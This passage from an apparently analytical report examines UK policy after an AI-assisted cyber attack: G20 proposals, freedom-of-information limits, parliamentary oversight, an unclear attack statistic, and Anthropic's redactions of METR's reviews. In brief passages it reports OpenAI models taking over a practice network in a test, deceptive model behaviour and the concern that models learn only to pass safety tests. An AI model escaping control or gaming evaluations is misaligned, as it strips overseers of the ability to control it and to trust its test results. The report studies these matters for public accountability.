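Many MPs were unhappy with the government's preparations even before the attack. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the security company NCC Group, in which 51% of MPs thought Britain was failing to keep pace with cyber risks and 47% thought it unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. A House of Lords committee had also criticised the preparations. NCC Group sells cyber security, and the survey measures MPs' opinions rather than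 the state of the defences, but MPs who hold those opinions are likely to support a stronger Bill.

### The Prime Minister's announcements of 30 November

Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee four days after the attack, with AISI's letter about the loss of human control due out the same afternoon. He announced three responses to the attack: an urgent investigation into its cause, an expert-led review at the DWP to find lessons for other departments, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Martin said it was unclear how the investigation differed from what the government does after any such incident.

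The Prime Minister also created an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Its job is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI as well as to manage it safely. Responsibility for AI is now spread across several departments, and the committee can settle their disputes quickly. If AISI reported that a model was dangerous while another department was planning to use it, ministers would at least hear both arguments together, though they would not necessarily decide in favour of safety.

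Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
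- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

The first principle is an aim that nobody yet knows how to guarantee, as AISI's letter made clear. The second and third are more practical, and governments could write them into law now. Britain has not done so, which may make it less persuasive when it asks others to. Burnham could answer that most of the leading developers are in the US and China, both G20 members, so an agreement that included both countries would achieve far more than a British law. But those two governments see each other as rivals in AI, and the Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements with US companies.

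AISI will have a large part in this. Burnham asked it to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. Even if leaders cannot agree on a compact, companies and individual governments could still adopt a common standard for testing or reporting on their own. The work will also take time from scientists who are already struggling to build tests hard enough for each new model.

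The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. NERV, Cyber Shield and the extra money for AISI come to £250 million. If all of that counts towards the £500 million, about half is left for everything else. Britain has roughly 30,000 schools, so even if they got the whole remainder, each would receive less than £10,000. The government can stretch this money by buying some protection centrally. A service that blocks a malicious server for every school at once costs far less than a security expert in each of them, although it does not replace old computers.

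The government has repeatedly delayed its National Cyber Action Plan, the part of its strategy that covers businesses and the wider economy, and now intends to publish it on 9 December. The Prime Minister's Office has promised a "generational upgrade" to the country's defences. Ministers have also said they will consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, though a law would still be a long way off. Liability would give software makers a financial reason to use AI to find flaws in their products before selling them, leaving the hospitals and councils that buy them with fewer to fix. It could also raise prices.

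## What the public cannot see and who can check it

When Andy Burnham announced his reviews of government cyber defences on 30 November, he explained his concern by telling MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the number of reports. Anyone judging such a claim needs to know what information is missing, why, and whether someone independent has seen it.

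### Why information is missing

Intelligence agencies hide their sources to protect them. If MI6 published a report from someone inside a foreign AI laboratory, that person could go to prison. Readers of a published assessment therefore can't tell how strong the evidence is. Only someone who knows the sources, such as an analyst, can see whether three reports came from three people or from one person who talked to three others.

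Companies also keep commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among them. Outsiders may learn a company's conclusion, for instance that AI is speeding up its research, but they cannot redo the calculation or look for another explanation.

Publishing some findings, such as the methods used to find the weaknesses in cryptography, would help attackers. While these findings stay secret, people who depend on the affected systems cannot judge their own risk or confirm that a fix works. The secrecy can usually end once most people have applied the fix.

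Tests that nobody has written up get the least attention of any gap in the public record. AISI and its American counterpart have each run dozens of evaluations but published detailed results for only some of them. Writing a report takes scientists' time, and a developer may not want the results made public. Readers would think models more dangerous than they are if testers wrote up only their most alarming results, and safer than they are if testers left out results that might annoy a developer. Without a list of every test, an outsider can't tell whether the published results overstate or understate the risk.

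### What freedom of information law covers

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a British public authority for information, and the authority normally has 20 working days to reply. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are not on the Act's list of public authorities, so they do not have to answer. Neither does the NCSC, because it is part of GCHQ, even though its job is to advise the public.

Section 23 of the Act prevents people from getting GCHQ's papers by asking another department that received them. It exempts anything that the agencies supplied, directly or indirectly, and anything that relates to them. The exemption is absolute, so the department does not have to consider whether publication would be in the public interest. It can even refuse to confirm that it has the papers. A request to the Cabinet Office for the numbers behind Burnham's statistic would probably fail, because those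 numbers came from the NCSC. Ministers can still choose to publish such numbers.

AISI is different because it belongs to the Cabinet Office, which the Freedom of Information Act covers. People can request its test plans, contracts or emails, and complain to the Information Commissioner about a refusal. For some exemptions, such as those for commercial interests and national security, officials must weigh the public interest before they refuse. AISI can also refuse, on other grounds, to release information that a company or an allied government gave it in confidence.

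Section 23 also protects any part of AISI's work that involves GCHQ. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, helped review the security design of Zero Energy, the practice network that OpenAI's models took over in November. A member of the public might get AISI's notes on how it scored the models, but not the NCSC's comments on the network. AISI needs the NCSC's knowledge of real attackers, but working more closely with the NCSC reduces what the public can obtain.

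The Act does not cover private companies, so nobody can use it to get information from Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI cannot compel them to share models, so even a successful request to AISI reveals only what a developer chose to share.

### What Parliament can find out

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), made up of nine MPs and peers, is the only parliamentary committee that regularly sees the agencies' secrets. The Justice and Security Act 2013 gives it oversight of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, though ministers can withhold some material. The Prime Minister can also require the committee to remove sensitive passages from a report, and the committee marks each cut with asterisks.

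The ISC's July 2023 report on China examined how Beijing acquires technology from British companies and universities. The report is relevant to the theft of AI models, but the committee finished it before the Bletchley summit and before AISI existed. The ISC could ask the NCSC for the November figures and the files behind them, although it might not be allowed to publish what it found. It is less well placed to examine AISI, which is not one of the agencies named in the 2013 Act.

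The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, also made up of MPs and peers, examines whether the government's plans make sense, and works mostly from unclassified evidence. It published a critical report on ransomware in December 2023, and in 2024 it held an inquiry into threats to democracy that covered AI-generated deepfakes. Both subjects concern people misusing technology rather than systems escaping control.

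The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has no regular access to secrets but has asked some of the most direct questions about frontier AI. In August 2023 it published an interim report on twelve challenges in governing AI, and in its final report the next year it revealed that some developers were not giving the institute their models. In a letter of 4 September 2026, which the House of Commons published, Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how the government had assessed the Hugging Face hack, which rules required companies to report such incidents, and how confident the government was in developers' own safety tests.

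Onwurah wanted a reply by 18 September. That day a different minister, Chris McDonald (2026), answered only her questions about the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. He wrote that the AI minister would respond separately on safety.

The ARIA answer shows what a committee can find out by asking. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public could not use the Act to request its papers. McDonald disclosed that officials had known since 31 July that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, was taking a job at Anthropic, and that they had agreed safeguards in August, before the job became public on 2 September. Clifford resigned four days later but stayed until November to allow a handover.

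The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee can put similar pressure on companies. Before its October hearing, the committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions, including whether companies would accept being required to report deceptive behaviour by their models. Ministers can be less forthcoming. When the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Narayan about regulation in September, Narayan's reply included a copy of an article he had written for The Times.

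### What the November attack figure leaves out

If the statistic Burnham gave in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) is right, the NCSC received more than six times as many reports of AI-assisted attacks in November as in an average month from May to October. He said the reports came from both public bodies and private companies, but he did not give the counts, which could greatly change what the statistic means.

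The NCSC received 1,831 reports of all kinds in the year to August 2026, or about 153 a month. If 1% of them had involved AI, it would have received about nine such reports in six months, and ten in November would have made Burnham's statement true. If 20% had involved AI, the statement would have required at least 184 in November, more than the NCSC's monthly average for all reports. One criminal gang might account for ten reports, but 184 would suggest a national problem.

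The public also cannot tell from the statistic how fast attacks were rising in November itself. Suppose the NCSC received one report a month from May to August, ten in September and twenty in October. That makes 34, so 35 reports in November would exceed the previous six months combined but be less than double October's number. A pattern like this is quite likely, since the NCSC had already noticed a rise beginning in September.

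Burnham did not define "AI-assisted" either. It could mean that an AI agent broke into a network by itself, or that a criminal used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing email. If it includes such emails, the true number of attacks must be very large, and the statistic mostly measures how many people reported them. It is also unclear whether the NCSC counts attacks or victims. An agent that tries the same weakness at 40 companies might produce 40 reports of one campaign.

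Victims also have to recognise that an attacker used AI, which is difficult because they usually see only commands and network traffic. The attacker's speed or traces of a known tool may be clues. Martin reported that on 24 November the NCSC named Artex and five other tools that attackers were using: Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. A company could have read this, searched its old records, and reported an October attack in the last week of November. Burnham's statistic would then count the attack in November, so part of the apparent rise would come from greater awareness.

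Publicity can have the same effect. The NCSC's Annual Review put AI attacks in the news on 3 November, and people who have just heard about a threat are more likely to look for it and report it. But companies may never notice the best-hidden attacks, so the true total could be higher than the NCSC's count in every month.

The direction of the statistic is still believable, though the size is much less certain. The NCSC had described a "marked rise" six days earlier, and its staff had seen evidence that the public has not.

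The NCSC has published more informative figures before. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reported the agency's June figure for incidents affecting infrastructure. That figure came with a count, a period and the share linked to hostile states, but no explanation of how the NCSC made those links. The agency's Annual Review also has several totals that are easy to confuse. NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026) draws lessons from 337 incidents, compared with 1,831 reports and 80 incidents that the agency considered nationally significant.

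If the NCSC keeps to its usual timetable, its next Annual Review will cover November 2026, but it will not appear until late 2027.

### Anthropic's redactions

At the same hearing, Byrne complained to Burnham about Anthropic's redactions. His complaint was justified, but he slightly misdescribed the subject as "using AI to keep AI safe". The evaluator METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

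In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI caused most of this acceleration but was very unsure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

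Much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret it. Outsiders therefore lost more by relying on METR's summary than they would have if the evidence had been clear, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how much a public summary can leave out. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

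"Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore accurate but misleading, since most readers would not guess that it meant 1.97. After seeing the private report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

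Byrne asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full assessment. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

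Anthropic's redactions are partly for safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against that. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more for a particular redaction.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He said the explanation reinforced his concern that companies were putting competition before public safety. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December because a parliamentary committee could read it without publishing it.

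This is a strong reply to White's argument, which was about competitors. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, because MPs do not normally go through security vetting and parliamentary privilege would protect an MP who read a trade secret aloud in the Commons. One compromise would be to let a few members read the report in a secure room without taking copies. Another would be to have AISI's scientists read it and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. The scientists are better qualified than most MPs to judge it, and they already handle Anthropic's secrets.

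### The case for secrecy and ways to publish more

METR's work also shows why some secrecy can help outsiders. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review completely. It made no redactions, and they didn't change their conclusions. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. For the assessment of research speed, METR saw far more but could publish a smaller share of it. Without the right to redact anything, Anthropic would probably have shown METR less.

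AISI likewise depends on developers being candid with it, and agencies that revealed their sources would soon lose some of them. These are good reasons to keep some details secret, but they do not justify withholding a count of attacks or a list of completed tests.

Reviewers who see secret material can also disagree with the company that shared it. Anthropic had argued in an earlier report that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Despite the criticism, Anthropic gave METR even more access later in the year.

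Britain could give reviewers a similar role in government. It already has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who reads secret material and publishes reports on whether the law works. A scientist with security clearance could do the same for AI assessments. The reviewer might confirm, without naming the sources, that several independent ones supported a judgement about China. The public would still have to trust the reviewer, so it would matter who appointed them and whether they had worked for an AI developer. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and a similar rule would be a sensible minimum for the reviewer.

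A government reviewer could also adopt METR's practice of explaining what its reports leave out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A one-sentence statement like this lets readers judge how much the gaps matter.

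In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that private review is enough. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to know whether training has only taught the models to pass them. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence made public, so that people can develop proper standards. This is a good argument against leaving all the work to a small group of cleared reviewers, who might share the same mistaken assumptions.

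Delayed publication would help protect both company secrets and attack methods. AISI could publish a fuller report on each model about a year after testing it, when newer models had replaced it and developers had fixed the flaws. Some details would have to stay secret for longer, because some cryptography takes more than a year to replace and an intelligence source may need protection for life. The report would come too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model, but outsiders could check whether AISI's early warnings had been right.

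The easiest improvement would be to publish proper statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation already expects departments to publish the data behind numbers that ministers quote. The NCSC could release a quarterly count of reported AI-assisted attacks, with a definition, the dates of each attack and its report, and how confident its analysts were that AI was involved. Attackers might learn a little from this. A gang that had launched 100 attacks and saw only 12 in the count would know that most had gone unnoticed or that nobody had recognised the AI. Rounding the numbers would make such guesses harder.

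### How to grade a public claim

The table ranks claims by how much an outsider can check, starting with the easiest to check. A claim's rank does not indicate how likely it is to be true, since a detailed technical report can still be wrong and an official may have good secret evidence for a claim.

| What has been published | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| A full technical report with working code | Anthropic's attack on a weaker version of the HAWK signature scheme | Repeat the work |
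| A technical report that describes the method and its flaws | AISI's November test on Zero Energy | Check whether the conclusion follows from the results |
| An independent review that describes its redactions | METR on Anthropic's research | Judge the reviewer and see where evidence is missing |
| An assessment with probabilities but secret evidence | The NCSC's May 2025 forecast | Compare the forecast with later events |
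| A statistic without counts or a method | Burnham's figure for November | Look for support elsewhere |
| A remark without a source | The MI6 chief's description of recursive self-improvement as "imminent" | Note it and wait for evidence |

Newspaper reports need an extra check against the original because people can drop a claim's caveats when they repeat it, as happened with the NCSC's ransomware forecast.

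It also helps to know what the speaker gains. An admission that could hurt a company's business, such as OpenAI's about monitoring, deserves extra weight. A security company's warning that everyone needs better security may be just as true, but readers should look for confirmation from a source with no financial interest in the claim.
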